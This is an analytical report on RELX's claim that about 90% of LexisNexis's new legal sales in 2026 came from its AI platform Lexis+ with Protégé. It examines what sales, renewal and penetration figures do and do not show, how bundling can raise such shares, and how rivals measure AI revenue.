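# AI products as 90% of new sales at LexisNexis

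## LexisNexis, its parent company and the July 2026 statement

On 23 July 2026 Erik Engstrom, chief executive of the information company RELX, told investors that about 90% of the value of new sales at its legal business, LexisNexis, came from an AI-enabled platform. LexisNexis runs one of the two best-known legal research services in the United States, alongside Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Lawyers use these services to find cases and statutes and to check that a case is still good law. The platform, Lexis+ with Protégé, combines the LexisNexis database with generative AI, software that writes text on request.

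Engstrom gave the figure on the conference call about RELX's half-year results, in reply to Nick Dempsey, an analyst at Barclays. Dempsey asked how much of the legal business's growth came from moving customers onto the AI platform for the first time, and how much came from customers who had already moved and were now paying for extras, such as linking the AI assistant to their internal documents. In the transcript, RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), Engstrom replies that new sales are "almost exclusively now" on Lexis+ with Protégé. He recalled that the company had spoken of "the vast majority" a year earlier. So far in 2026, he said, "pretty much like 90% of the value of new sales" came from "the AI enabled platform", as did roughly three-quarters of the value of renewed contracts.

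Dempsey had asked how the growth divided between upgrades and extras, but Engstrom told him which platform the sales were on instead. A 90% share would be consistent with growth almost wholly from upgrades or mostly from extras. Engstrom did call the first move to the platform "the starting point of the future growth opportunity, not the endpoint". Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs then asked for a recent example of something customers pay for beyond the upgrade. Nick Luff, RELX's chief financial officer, named Lex Machina, which RELX had recently built into the platform. The tool draws on past lawsuits to help a lawyer judge whether to take a case and how long it might last. Luff gave no price or sales figure for it.

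The 90% figure was a spoken estimate. Engstrom had left it out of his prepared remarks, and in the results summary RELX (2026) published that morning, he mentioned "strong new sales" without a percentage. "Pretty much like 90%" is best read as about nine tenths of new sales in roughly the first half of the year.

### What LexisNexis sells

LexisNexis has 11,900 employees and customers in more than 150 countries (LexisNexis, 2026). Its core product is access to a very large collection of court decisions, legislation, legal commentary, news and public records. Customers pay for the gathering, editing and linking, since anyone can, at least in principle, read a court decision without LexisNexis. Mike Walsh, who heads the business, described that work to a J.P. Morgan analyst in September 2025, in a conversation that RELX published as *Legal in an AI World* (2025). LexisNexis monitors more than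 3,000 courts. Some supply their decisions only on paper, so the company sends people to fetch them. The documents arrive in thousands of formats, and LexisNexis has to standardise them before anyone can search them properly. Editors then summarise the points of law in each case. Shepard's, a citation service that dates from 1873, shows how later courts have treated a decision, including whether it is still valid.

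Law firms and corporate legal departments bring in around 70% of the division's revenue. The rest comes from government bodies, law schools, and companies that buy news, company information and public records. Engstrom did not say whether his 90% figure covered all of these customers or only the law firms and legal departments.

### Where the Legal division sits in RELX

RELX reports LexisNexis as its Legal division, one of four business areas. The revenue figures below come from RELX's August 2026 investor overview (RELX, 2026), except the half-year figure for the scientific business, which comes from RELX's *Fast Facts* (2026). RELX accounts for print separately, so the four areas add up to slightly less than the group's £9.6bn for 2025.

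| Business area | What it sells | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Data and scoring tools for fraud, financial crime and insurance | £3,485m | £1,810m |
| Scientific, Technical & Medical | Journals, databases and research tools | £2,714m | £1.4bn |
| Legal | Legal and business information, analytics and drafting tools | £1,806m | £959m |
| Exhibitions | Trade shows and related digital tools | £1,186m | £575m |

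Legal makes up a little under a fifth of the group's revenue. It was the fastest-growing of the four areas in the first half of 2026, at 10%.

Despite its name, LexisNexis Risk Solutions belongs to the Risk division, not Legal. Walsh recalled that when he joined, the risk business was a small operation inside Legal, with revenue of about twenty million, which had grown out of collecting public records and adding risk scores to them. He is now chief executive of both. In April 2026 LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) announced that he would take charge there from 1 July while keeping the legal job, and that the two divisions would continue to operate independently.

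On the same call, Engstrom said that over 90% of the Risk division's revenue comes from "machine-to-machine interactions", in which a customer's computer system, at a bank or an insurer for example, queries the Risk database and receives the result directly, without a person looking anything up. This figure covers all of the division's revenue rather than just new sales. It describes how the product reaches customers and is unrelated to how many lawyers are buying generative AI.

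### From Lexis Advance to Lexis+ with Protégé

Until 2020 the main LexisNexis product was Lexis Advance, an online research service. The company sold most of its analytical tools separately, so a firm that wanted to search case law and study patterns in past litigation bought two products. On 14 September 2020, LexisNexis announced the commercial launch of Lexis+, which combined research, practical guidance and a tool for analysing legal briefs on a single platform (LexisNexis, 2020). It retired the Lexis Advance brand at the same time, at least in the United States. Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis launches Lexis+ and retires the Advance brand* reported that Lexis Advance was renamed Lexis and became the standard service, while Lexis+ became the premium one.

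Lexis+ AI followed in 2023. It added generative AI to Lexis+, and the company sold it as an upgrade. The company then introduced Protégé, an assistant that can carry out multistep tasks and tailor its drafts to the individual lawyer. Customers could try a preview in autumn 2024, and the full commercial launch came in January 2025. According to Walsh, existing Lexis+ AI subscribers received a basic version of Protégé, but connecting it to a firm's own documents cost extra. Dempsey was asking about this kind of additional purchase.

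RELX now calls the combined product Lexis+ with Protégé, though the new name came into use late in some countries. In September 2025 Walsh expected Protégé to be available almost everywhere within several months. Yet the Austrian business announced its move from Lexis+ AI to Lexis+ with Protégé only on 17 September 2026, eight weeks after Engstrom's call, in APA-OTS's *LexisNexis setzt auf neue Agentic AI Technologie für Recht & Steuer* (2026). "The AI enabled platform" in Engstrom's answer therefore probably includes sales under both names. He had mentioned the two together when he recalled the previous year's share.

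Walsh said that customers typically increased their spending by a double-digit amount when they moved from Lexis Advance to Lexis+, and often by more when they moved to Lexis+ AI. By July 2026, the AI platform was the current premium version of the research service and the one RELX most wanted to sell.

### Three-year subscriptions

LexisNexis sells access mainly through enterprise subscriptions, in which one contract covers a whole organisation. Walsh said these run for three years and are priced by the capabilities a customer takes, with no charge per seat. A firm that cuts lawyers therefore does not automatically pay less. On the July call, Engstrom said subscriptions made up 85% of the legal business. The figure in the August overview is 84%, with transactional sales making up the rest.

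Contracts of this length delay the effect of any new product on revenue. A firm that signed for Lexis+ in early 2025 might not renegotiate its main contract until early 2028. Walsh said that LexisNexis had given some AI features to existing customers straight away and sold others as separate modules. But most of the revenue changes only when contracts are renewed. When an analyst asked whether growth in Legal could keep accelerating, Engstrom said that because so much of the business is on subscription, investors should expect improvement to come gradually, not every six or twelve months.

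The subscription also protects customers from bills that rise with use. Model providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and some legal software companies have begun to pass that cost on. Sean Fitzpatrick, who runs LexisNexis's legal business worldwide, said in Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products* that the company had no plans to do so. He said one customer had expected to pay another vendor $300,000 and was billed $500,000. Walsh had been less definite ten months earlier, when he said that charging by transaction was "certainly not off the table".

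### How the press reported the statement

The Global Legal Post's *LexisNexis posts 10% H1 revenue jump as AI drives growth* stayed close to Engstrom's statement, reporting that "AI-enabled products" accounted for around 90% of the value of new sales. Engstrom had referred to one platform rather than an unspecified number of products, but the article kept the approximation and made clear that the share was by value. The placement of a second quotation is a bigger problem. Directly after the 90% and the renewal figure, the article introduces with "He added" a passage that ends with the words "a very positive trend". In the transcript, Engstrom says those words earlier, in a reply to George Webb of Morgan Stanley, when describing the spread of Lexis+ with Protégé among customers and how much they used it.

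The story reached Sweden on Monday 27 July, when the legal newspaper Dagens Juridik published *Lexisnexis* (Karpmyr, 2026). The article credited the Global Legal Post and shortened its account. It said that "AI-produkter" (AI products) now made up 90% of new sales, without the word "around" or any mention of value. The remark about a very positive trend follows immediately, so a Swedish reader would naturally take it as Engstrom's comment on the 90%.

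Later that day the business site Realtid published *AI tar över juridiken* (Colliander, 2026), which cites both earlier articles. Its headline says that nine out of ten choose the new technology, which is a claim about the number of buyers rather than the value of sales. If a few large firms account for most of the money, 90% of sales by value could come from far fewer than 90% of customers. The body of the article more accurately refers to nine out of ten kronor of new sales, but it also says Engstrom described the 90% as a clear sign of where the legal business is heading. His closest remark in the transcript is that new sales in general are an important indicator of momentum.

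Both Swedish articles say the call took place on a Friday, but 23 July was a Thursday. This minor error suggests that neither journalist had checked RELX's own record. More importantly, both articles call LexisNexis a "legal tech" company. On the call, Engstrom carefully distinguished RELX's "information-based" business from the much larger market for legal software, where he said RELX did not plan to compete directly with technology companies. The Swedish label places LexisNexis in that software market. RELX has encouraged the confusion to some extent, because its *LexisNexis Legal & Professional FAQ* describes the business as having evolved from a research platform into one for "legal workflow, analytics and decision".

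Fitzpatrick, like the journalists, referred to products rather than the platform. On the day of the call he told Legal IT Insider that 90% of "new business" came from "AI related products". He said Lexis+ with Protégé was the main driver, but that the Protégé brand now covered 15 generative AI products, including Intelligize, which analyses company filings, and PatentSight, a patent analytics service. LexisNexis repeated his wording in a press release the same day, but the release refers readers to the interview and so is not separate confirmation.

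Fitzpatrick's category looks wider than Engstrom's, yet both men gave the figure as 90%. The additional products may bring in very little new business, or the figure may be rounded enough to fit both definitions. Engstrom's version is safer to use because he was answering an analyst on the record and specified that the 90% was a share of the value of new sales.

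## What a share of new sales measures

New sales are the contracts a company wins in a given period. In a subscription business, they are small compared with the contracts the company already holds, so the AI platform could account for 90% of LexisNexis's new sales while most of its customers still used an older product. How far the whole customer base has moved depends mainly on what existing customers choose when they renew. Engstrom gave a lower figure for renewals, about three quarters.

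### New sales, renewals, contract value and revenue

Suppose a law firm signs its first contract with LexisNexis on 1 July, for three years at £100,000 a year. The contract counts towards new sales in the period when the firm signs it. RELX did not define new sales exactly on the July 2026 call, but Engstrom used the term for newly won business and gave a separate figure for renewals. The contract then counts towards neither figure until it comes up for renewal three years later. If the firm signs again, the contract counts towards renewal value, which is the value of contracts that come up for renewal in a period and that customers sign again.

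Contract value is the total value of all contracts in force on a given date, so a firm's three-year contract counts towards it for the full three years. Penetration is the share of a product line's contract value that has moved to a particular platform. If the firm chose Lexis+ with Protégé, its contract adds to that platform's penetration throughout the term.

Recognised revenue is the money a company books in its accounts as it provides the service. The firm's contract adds £50,000 to revenue in the first calendar year, because the service runs for only half of that year, then £100,000 in each of the next two years and £50,000 in the last. A sale therefore takes time to show up fully in revenue, even when the customer starts using the product at once.

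RELX has not said whether it records a contract at its annual value or at its value over the whole term. This firm's three-year contract would count as £100,000 under the first method and £300,000 under the second. Recording the whole term would raise the AI share if customers signed longer contracts for the AI platform than for the older products, but the method would make no difference if all contracts were the same length.

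Engstrom has used different terms for penetration: "contract value" in July 2025, "revenue penetration" in October 2025 and "share of revenue" in July 2026. These measures should be close for a mostly subscription business, though the share of revenue will lag the share of contract value while customers are still moving to the AI products.

### Engstrom's caution about new sales

Before asking about Lexis+ AI, Dempsey had asked Engstrom whether strong new sales in three RELX divisions, including Legal, gave him confidence about growth in the following year and beyond. According to RELX's transcript, Engstrom replied that new sales were a small part of the company's overall revenue and not the most important factor in the current year's growth. He said they "might not even be a big indicator" of where revenue would go over the next 12 months, but he considered them an important sign of momentum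 and, over time, a driver of growth.

He was talking about RELX as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to Legal, which is also mainly a subscription business. Five months earlier, in RELX's *Full Year Results Webcast* (2026), Luff had also agreed with Dempsey's suggestion that the strong new sales of 2025 would have only a modest effect on growth in 2026 and would matter more in 2027, 2028 and later. On that timetable, the sales behind the 90% figure would affect growth mainly from 2027 onwards.

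The 90% share also doesn't measure total new sales, a limit Engstrom did not mention. If new sales fell by half and the AI platform still made up 90% of them, the headline number would be the same.

### What RELX has disclosed since 2024

RELX published little about adoption in 2024. On a 24 October call, transcribed in RELX's *9 Month Trading Update* (2024), four of the five analysts asked about Lexis+ AI, and Luff referred all four to a seminar the following week. The seminar slides, RELX's *Legal Investor Seminar* (2024), explain how LexisNexis sold Lexis+ AI but do not give a share of sales, renewals or contract value. Executives may have given some benchmarks aloud in 2024, because Engstrom later referred to what the company had said about adoption that year.

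The prepared remarks on Legal from the February 2025 results call were no more specific. They described Lexis+ AI as having "made good progress" in the United States and abroad, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

By July 2025 Engstrom was describing shares, but he still gave no percentages for sales and renewals. Lisa Yang of Goldman Sachs asked him what proportion of customers upgraded when their contracts came up for renewal. His answer is in RELX's *Half Year Results* (2025), and he updated it three months later in RELX's *Trading Update Call* (2025). The table shows his wording beside the July 2026 figures.

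| Date of call | AI share of new sales | AI share of renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | "the vast majority" | "the majority" |
| 23 October 2025 | "the vast majority" | "a pretty clear majority" |
| 23 July 2026 | "pretty much like 90%" | "roughly 3/4" |

The share of new sales may have barely changed since July 2025. Ninety per cent is a vast majority, so the figure could already have been close to 90% then. Engstrom's remark in 2026 that new sales were "increasingly" on the platform suggests some rise, but its size is unknown.

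Renewals clearly shifted toward generative AI. In October 2025 Engstrom said that contracts including it had passed half of all renewals "about a year, year and a half ago", or between spring and autumn 2024. The share rose to about three quarters in the first half of 2026, roughly two years later. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covered Lexis+ AI and "other generative AI integrated platforms", while the second covered the Lexis+ with Protégé package. If the later definition is narrower, the true rise was slightly larger.

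Asked about adoption on the February 2026 call, Luff said the number of customers with an enterprise-wide subscription to Lexis+ AI had more than doubled in a year. He did not express adoption as a share, and people outside the company can't calculate penetration from his answer because they don't know the starting number or the size of the contracts.

RELX reported again on 22 October 2026. *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the legal business grew 10% over the first nine months, the same rate as at the half year. Neither that article nor *RELX Q3 2026 TU earnings summary* (Quartr, 2026), an automated digest of the update, includes a newer figure for AI products' share of sales or renewals, so the July figures appear to be the latest.

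### How far the customer base has moved

In July 2025, Engstrom said that Lexis+, the 2020 platform without generative AI, had reached about 80% of contract value after around four years, and that Lexis+ AI had reached about 20% after roughly one. In October he said the newer product's penetration curve was similar to the older one's but "a little faster". Walsh had said the same in September, in a conversation published by RELX, and added that smaller firms were moving somewhat more quickly.

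In July 2026 Engstrom said Lexis+ with Protégé was still on the same curve by share of revenue, but he did not say how far along it was. The product was about three years old by then. A straight line from 20% after one year to 80% after four reaches 60% after three, so penetration of about 60% would fit what he said. However, adoption rarely follows a straight line, and RELX has not confirmed any such number.

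He also said the number of institutions on the platform was probably growing slightly faster than the platform's share of revenue. This would happen if the customers now joining had smaller contracts, on average, than those who joined earlier. A count of customers would then overstate how much revenue had moved to the platform.

Even if the 60% figure were confirmed, it would be unclear how much of the division it covered. In July 2025 Engstrom said that Lexis+ AI in the United States addressed about half of Legal's revenue base, whereas Scopus AI, a research tool in RELX's scientific division, addressed less than 5% of that division's revenue. Both products had reached the 20% mark, Lexis+ AI after about a year and Scopus AI after about 18 months. That 20% amounts to about 10% of Legal's revenue for Lexis+ AI, but less than 1% of the scientific division's revenue for Scopus AI.

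Engstrom did not say whether the 20% for Lexis+ AI referred to the American product alone. It probably did, at least mostly, since LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in the United States first. By the same arithmetic, 60% penetration of the American product would be 30% of the division's revenue, plus whatever revenue had moved in other countries.

### A hypothetical example

The company in this example is hypothetical. Its third-year percentages match Engstrom's July 2026 figures, but the other inputs are not estimates of LexisNexis's business.

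The company starts with contracts worth 100 a year. Each runs for three years, and a third come up for renewal each year. The company also makes new sales worth 5 a year. No customer cancels and no prices rise, even for customers who move to the AI platform.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AI share of renewals | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| AI renewals | 6.7 | 18.3 | 25.0 |
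| New sales | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI share of new sales | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| AI new sales | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| AI contracts at year end | 9.2 | 31.5 | 61.0 |
| All contracts at year end | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Penetration | 9% | 29% | 53% |

At the end of the third year, the AI platform accounts for 61 of the 115 in contract value, or 53%. It accounted for 90% of that year's new sales, but those sales were worth only 4.5, about 4% of the total. Almost half the contract value is still in older products because many of those customers renewed in the first or second year, when fewer were choosing AI, and their contracts have not expired.

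Revenue lags further behind. If customers sign evenly through the year, a contract signed in year three contributes half a year's revenue on average. The AI platform then accounts for about 41% of the revenue recognised in year three, and new AI sales made that year account for only 2%.

The first-year renewal figure of 20% is probably too low for LexisNexis, since Engstrom said that AI passed half of renewals during 2024. Raising only that figure to 50% lifts penetration from 9% to 18% at the end of year one and from 53% to 62% at the end of year three. The 18% is close to the 20% that Engstrom reported for Lexis+ AI after about a year, so his statements about renewals and penetration are roughly consistent.

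Changing the share of new sales affects penetration far less than changing the share of renewals. Raising the AI platform's share of new contracts in year three from 90% to 100% would increase penetration by less than half a percentage point, while adding the same ten points to its share of that year's renewals would increase it by about three. The three-quarters figure is therefore more useful than the 90% for estimating how much of LexisNexis's business has moved.

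The assumption that nobody cancels also matters, because a rising share could partly reflect customers leaving. If customers with contracts worth 5 left the older products during the third year, the AI platform would account for 61 of 110, and penetration would rise to 55% with no extra sales.

Renewal shares become harder to interpret once the first AI contracts expire. In year four of the example, contracts worth 38.3 from year one come up for renewal again, and 9.2 of that is already on the AI platform. If all of those customers renew, AI accounts for 24% of renewals even if no one else upgrades. At LexisNexis, the earliest three-year contracts for Lexis+ AI, from 2023, would expire during 2026. From then on, the reported renewal share will include a growing number of customers who upgraded years earlier, so it could keep rising even if upgrades slowed.

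### What RELX has not disclosed

RELX has not published the size of Legal's new sales. It can't be calculated from the division's growth rate, because growth also includes upgrades and price rises, and cancellations reduce it. Legal's revenue was £1,806m in 2025. If new sales equalled 2% of that, 90% of them would be about £33m, and if they equalled 10%, about £163m.

It is also unclear whether an upgrade by an existing customer counts as a new sale, which could considerably change what the 90% means. LexisNexis sells the Lexis+ AI upgrade and the Protégé extras partly to existing customers. If a customer paying 100 a year for Lexis+ renews on the AI platform for 115, LexisNexis could record the full 115 as a renewal, or 100 as a renewal and the extra 15 as a new sale.

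If new sales include only the extra 15 a customer pays to upgrade, they will lean towards AI almost automatically, because customers pay that charge only when they move to the AI platform. Suppose half of all new sales were upgrade charges, and the other half came from new customers, who spent 80% of their money on the AI platform. AI's combined share would be 90%, which would overstate its share of new customers' spending.

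Modules that customers add mid-contract seem likely to count as new sales, since they are not renewals, but RELX has not said so. When Dempsey asked about upgrades and extras, Engstrom did not answer directly.

The 90% may refer to everything the Legal division sells or only to its legal research platform. Customers other than law firms and corporate legal departments provide about 30% of the division's revenue. If they also accounted for 30% of new sales, and none of those sales were on the AI platform, AI products could not exceed about 70% of the whole division's new sales.

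A figure of 90% for the whole division would therefore require those other customers either to make few new purchases or to buy the AI platform too. Both are possible to some extent, since Engstrom described these segments in October 2025 as typically slower-growing, and government bodies and law schools need legal research. But a company that wants only news seems less likely to buy a legal assistant. The narrower reading seems more likely because Dempsey had asked specifically about customers of the legal platform, but Engstrom's answer could mean either.

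## What counts as an AI product

Lexis+ with Protégé includes an AI assistant and the legal database that LexisNexis was selling long before generative AI. Engstrom's 90% includes the full price of the platform, whichever part the customer wanted. How much of that money pays for AI depends partly on how closely the assistant and the database work together and partly on whether customers can buy one without the other.

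### How the platform answers a question

Suppose a lawyer asks whether an employer can enforce a non-compete clause against someone it has dismissed. A chatbot with no access to a legal database would answer from patterns its language model learned in training. It could miss a recent judgment or cite a convincing case that does not exist. Lexis+ with Protégé reduces these risks through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model with the question, so the model can base its answer on them.

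LexisNexis prepares the collection before anyone asks a question. Besides adding the editors' summaries, it tags documents, links them to each other, and matches different versions of the same name. In the conversation that RELX published, Walsh said that the name of the law firm Quinn Emanuel appears in 75 spellings. A search that treated each spelling as a separate firm would miss many of the firm's cases. Luff told analysts in July 2026 that this preparation also tends to reduce the number of tokens the platform uses.

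The platform searches for cases, statutes and commentary relevant to the question. Walsh said it can take account of the lawyer's practice area and jurisdiction, and whether the client is the plaintiff or defendant. Jurisdiction matters for the non-compete question because the rules differ from place to place.

The software also has to choose a language model. In September 2025 Walsh said that a customer might be using any of fourteen. According to Luff, the platform selects a model for each step, so several models may contribute to one answer. Fitzpatrick told Legal IT Insider that the database allows LexisNexis to get better results from smaller models, which helps it control costs. Lawyers can also pick a model themselves, according to LexisNexis' British product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*.

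The model then drafts an answer with links to its sources. The platform checks the citations using Shepard's, which Walsh said distinguishes about a hundred ways later courts can treat a case. A court may, for example, challenge a decision without overturning it. Other software checks that the links are valid. The lawyer can see the sources and an outline of the reasoning, and is expected to review both.

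A link check should expose an invented case, and Shepard's should flag one that a higher court has overruled, but neither establishes that a valid case supports the sentence that cites it. The search may also miss the most important case, which would lead the model to write a well-referenced but wrong answer. Walsh said hallucinations, or invented statements, were "basically not an issue for us", but that is the seller's assessment, and only independent tests can show whether it is correct.

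His statement that answers come only from LexisNexis's vetted content cannot be true of every mode, because General AI, which the company began previewing in August 2025, adds material from the open web. The British page advertises the same option. LexisNexis applies its own filters and citation checks to web results, but its editors have not prepared the underlying pages.

### Agents, workflows and the single prompt box

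The platform can also carry out longer tasks. Walsh called Protégé "agentic", meaning that a user gives it a goal and the software plans the steps, uses other tools and produces a result under human supervision. In the non-compete example, the lawyer could ask for a letter to the former employee, and the software would need to research the law, read the employment contract, draft the letter and check any citations.

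Prebuilt workflows set out some of these steps in advance. In one example on the LexisNexis page, Protégé explains the topic, searches case law and statutes, consults commentary and then compiles an answer. Other workflows draft contracts, court motions or questions that the opposing party must answer under oath. Walsh said in September 2025 that there were more than sixty workflow capabilities.

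Some of these tasks depend more on the customer's documents than on the LexisNexis database. A lawyer who wants a summary of an uploaded contract, for example, may need no case law. The platform can also connect to the systems where firms store their files, such as iManage, NetDocuments and SharePoint, and use a firm's earlier work to draft in its style. LexisNexis bought Henchman to help build these connections. These features make the platform partly a workflow tool, although RELX describes its business as information-based.

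On 27 October 2026 LexisNexis announced that it was bringing more of its products together behind a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). The company's announcement, which appears in Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026), says lawyers had complained about moving between several AI systems to finish one matter and supplying the same background each time. From the new box, Protégé can draw on litigation statistics from Lex Machina, company disclosures from Intelligize, court dockets from CourtLink and legal news from Law360, as well as the firm's own files. The lawyer can select the sources or let the software choose.

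The same release introduced Shepard's Verify, which checks documents written by lawyers as well as those drafted with AI. It assesses whether quotations are accurate and whether a cited case supports the point it is cited for, which link and validity checks would not test. Legal Futures published the text as material from LexisNexis, so it describes what the company designed the feature to do and is not evidence of how well the feature works.

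The single prompt box came three months after Engstrom's statement, so it cannot have contributed to the 90% figure. It could affect later figures, because products that LexisNexis once sold separately are becoming part of the platform.

### Platform sales, AI-related products and payment for AI

Engstrom spoke of sales "coming from the AI enabled platform". By this definition, a £100,000 contract for Lexis+ with Protégé adds the full £100,000 to the AI total, whatever the customer's reasons for buying it.

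Fitzpatrick's phrase "AI related products" also covers the other products under the Protégé name. A company could buy PatentSight for its patent data without subscribing to a legal research service. That sale would count in Fitzpatrick's total but apparently not in Engstrom's.

A narrower measure would count only the money customers pay for the AI functions. If the same database cost £85,000 without the assistant, the AI portion of the £100,000 contract would be £15,000. This measure is closest to what many readers would take "sales of AI" to mean, but RELX does not report it.

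Even with access to every contract, an accountant would find it difficult to divide the price between data and AI. The assistant is worth more because it can search the database, and it may add to the database's value by making it easier to use. Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, has similarly told its investors that its content "grounds the AI outputs" and that professional-grade results are impossible without it. If both companies are right, part of the value comes from the combination, so any division of the price is somewhat arbitrary.

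None of these figures measures whether customers use the AI. If a small firm subscribes to Lexis+ with Protégé for its case law and never opens the assistant, Engstrom and Fitzpatrick would both count the entire contract. The narrow measure would count only what the firm paid extra for the assistant, if anything.

Suppose the firm had asked for the database alone and the salesperson could not offer it. Engstrom and Fitzpatrick would still count the full contract, but we could not infer from it whether the firm wanted AI. The narrow measure could not be calculated either, because there would be no price without AI to compare with the contract price.

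Lex Machina raises a different problem, because LexisNexis sold it separately before building it into the platform. If a firm spends £20,000 a year on Lex Machina's litigation statistics as a separate product, Engstrom's platform total excludes that money. If the firm later buys the same statistics as part of the platform, the total includes the £20,000. The AI share then rises, although the firm is paying the same amount for much the same information.

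Lex Machina might also have counted as AI from the beginning. Walsh said LexisNexis built its older decision tools largely with "extractive AI", which finds and organises information in existing documents. Engstrom and Fitzpatrick appear to mean generative AI, but the phrases "AI enabled" and "AI related" don't make that clear.

Some uses of AI fall outside the platform figure. Walsh said LexisNexis had given nearly all existing customers an AI tool called Snapshot for searching court dockets, without waiting for them to upgrade. A customer that used Snapshot but renewed an older subscription would not have added to the AI share of renewals. LexisNexis also licenses its AI technology to other software companies. Fitzpatrick gave the example of Luminance, whose users can ask its assistant a legal research question and get an answer from Protégé. RELX does not say whether these new licences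 count towards the 90%. They probably make little difference, since Walsh described no single partnership as material.

### How packaging can raise the share

A company that adds AI to its main product and stops selling the old version can raise the AI share of its new sales to 100% without persuading any customer to choose AI. This is the most serious objection to treating the 90% figure as a measure of demand for AI.

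The table shows a hypothetical company with ten new customers, each willing to pay £100,000 for its legal database. The version with an AI assistant costs £115,000 unless stated otherwise. The 15% difference is an assumption, chosen because Walsh described the usual increase on moving to Lexis+ AI as double-digit.

| What the company offers | Total new sales | Share on the AI platform | Extra paid for the AI version |
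|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions; three customers choose AI | £1,045,000 | 33% | £45,000 (4%) |
| AI version only, at the old price of £100,000 | £1,000,000 | 100% | £0 |
| AI version only, at £115,000; all ten accept | £1,150,000 | 100% | £150,000 (13%) |
| Both versions; nine customers choose AI | £1,135,000 | 91% | £135,000 (12%) |

Between the first and second rows, the AI share triples while total sales fall. The share rises only because the company stopped selling the alternative, not because customers became more interested in AI. In the third row, customers pay more, but some may be accepting a price rise to keep access to case law. The last row is the only one where a share of about 90% shows that customers wanted the AI version enough to pay extra for it.

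Even there, the extra money makes up only 12% of sales, although the 91% figure comes from the same ten contracts. A headline that AI accounts for nine tenths of sales could easily make readers think customers spend nine tenths of their money on AI functions.

LexisNexis can reasonably reply that customers usually pay more when they move to the AI version, and that law firms can negotiate, stay on an older product or go to Westlaw. If firms saw no value in the assistant, LexisNexis should have had trouble selling the more expensive version to so many.

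The optional extras support this reply better than the platform figure does. Walsh said that many customers had paid to connect Protégé to their own documents, and that this led to a further double-digit increase in spending, larger than for earlier upgrades. These customers already had the database and a basic assistant, so they must have been paying for something else. Some of the money presumably covers the link to their document systems, but this is still the closest RELX has come to describing a payment for AI functions alone. It has not published the number of these customers or the total they spend.

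RELX has not said whether a new customer can buy Lexis+ without generative AI. Engstrom's figure leaves about 10% of new sales off the AI platform, but those sales could be Lexis+ subscriptions, simpler research services, or news and company data. He describes new sales as "almost exclusively" on the platform, which could be because buyers strongly prefer it or because LexisNexis offers few other options.

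Existing customers have clearly had a choice, at least until recently. About a quarter of renewal value was still going to other products in the first half of 2026. Customers at renewal also know the older service and what it costs them. The roughly three-quarters of renewal value going to AI products is therefore better evidence of willingness to pay for AI than the 90% share of new sales. However, part of the remaining quarter may come from customers who buy only news or public records and have no AI upgrade to consider.

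Engstrom compared the move to the AI platform with the move from print to electronic publishing. LexisNexis had to get customers off printed books before it could sell them analytical tools, he said, and the AI platform is the next foundation of that kind. The comparison helps explain why the company is so keen to move every customer to the platform. It also suggests the AI share of new sales will eventually lose its meaning. Once nearly all legal research was electronic, investors could learn little from the electronic share of new sales beyond which format publishers were selling.

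### How Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer measure AI

RELX's two closest listed rivals in professional information also publish measures of AI in their business. Each counts something different.

In its presentation for the third quarter of 2025, Thomson Reuters defined its generative AI percentage as the share of annualised contract value that comes from products it classes as generative AI enabled. Annualised contract value is the yearly value of all subscription contracts active on a given date. Because the contracts are annualised, their length does not affect the figure, whereas it might affect RELX's.

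The closest equivalent at LexisNexis is penetration rather than the share of new sales. At the hypothetical company in the previous section, AI accounted for 90% of new sales in the third year but only 53% of contract value. If that company reported AI's share of new sales and an identical rival reported AI's share of contract value, the rival would wrongly appear to be far behind.

The Thomson Reuters measure also covers a wider business. The company had revenue of $1,833m in the third quarter of 2026, and its Legal Professionals segment provided $788m, or 43%, of that (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Most of the rest came from corporate customers, tax and accounting firms, and the Reuters news agency. Organic revenue, which excludes the effects of currency movements and acquisitions, grew 10% for the company and 9% for the legal segment. The highlights of those results do not include an AI share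 of contract value.

Thomson Reuters sold a 51% stake in its print business on 1 October 2026. If its contract value included print subscriptions before the sale, removing them would raise the AI percentage even without new AI sales.

Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company that sells information and software to doctors, accountants and lawyers, measures its AI products by their share of revenue. Nancy McKinstry, then its chief executive, said in the *2025 Full-Year Report* (2026) that nearly 70% of digital revenues came from "AI-powered solutions". The company's *2025 Annual Report* rounds this to 70%. The figure excludes print revenue and covers the whole group. Legal and regulatory products brought in only 17% of group revenue in the first half of 2026.

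Wolters Kluwer reported in its *2026 Half-Year Report* (2026) that more than 90% of American customers on the Enterprise Edition of UpToDate, a medical reference service, had adopted its Expert AI assistant within nine months of the assistant's commercial release. This is a share of customers for a single product, and a large hospital group and a small one could each count as one customer. The percentage also does not show whether customers paid extra for the assistant.

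| Company | Latest figure | What it counts as AI | Out of what total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | About 90%, first half of 2026 | New sales of the AI platform, by value | New sales, either in the Legal division or on its research platform |
| RELX | About 75%, first half of 2026 | Renewals on the AI platform, by value | Renewal value, with the same uncertainty |
| Thomson Reuters | None in the highlights for the third quarter of 2026 | Contracts for generative AI enabled products | Annualised value of active subscriptions across the company |
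| Wolters Kluwer | Nearly 70%, for 2025 | Revenue from "AI-powered solutions" | Digital revenue across the company |
| Wolters Kluwer | Over 90%, August 2026 | Customers that have adopted UpToDate Expert AI | American UpToDate Enterprise Edition customers |

Ranking these companies by percentage would mix new contracts with existing ones, money with customer numbers, and different meanings of AI. Wolters Kluwer's 70% covers 2025, but the company released UpToDate Expert AI only towards the end of that year, and its new AI modules for tax firms had just under 250 subscribing firms by August 2026. These products could hardly have produced most of the company's digital revenue for 2025, so "AI-powered" probably includes established products that use older kinds of AI or have gained a newer AI feature.

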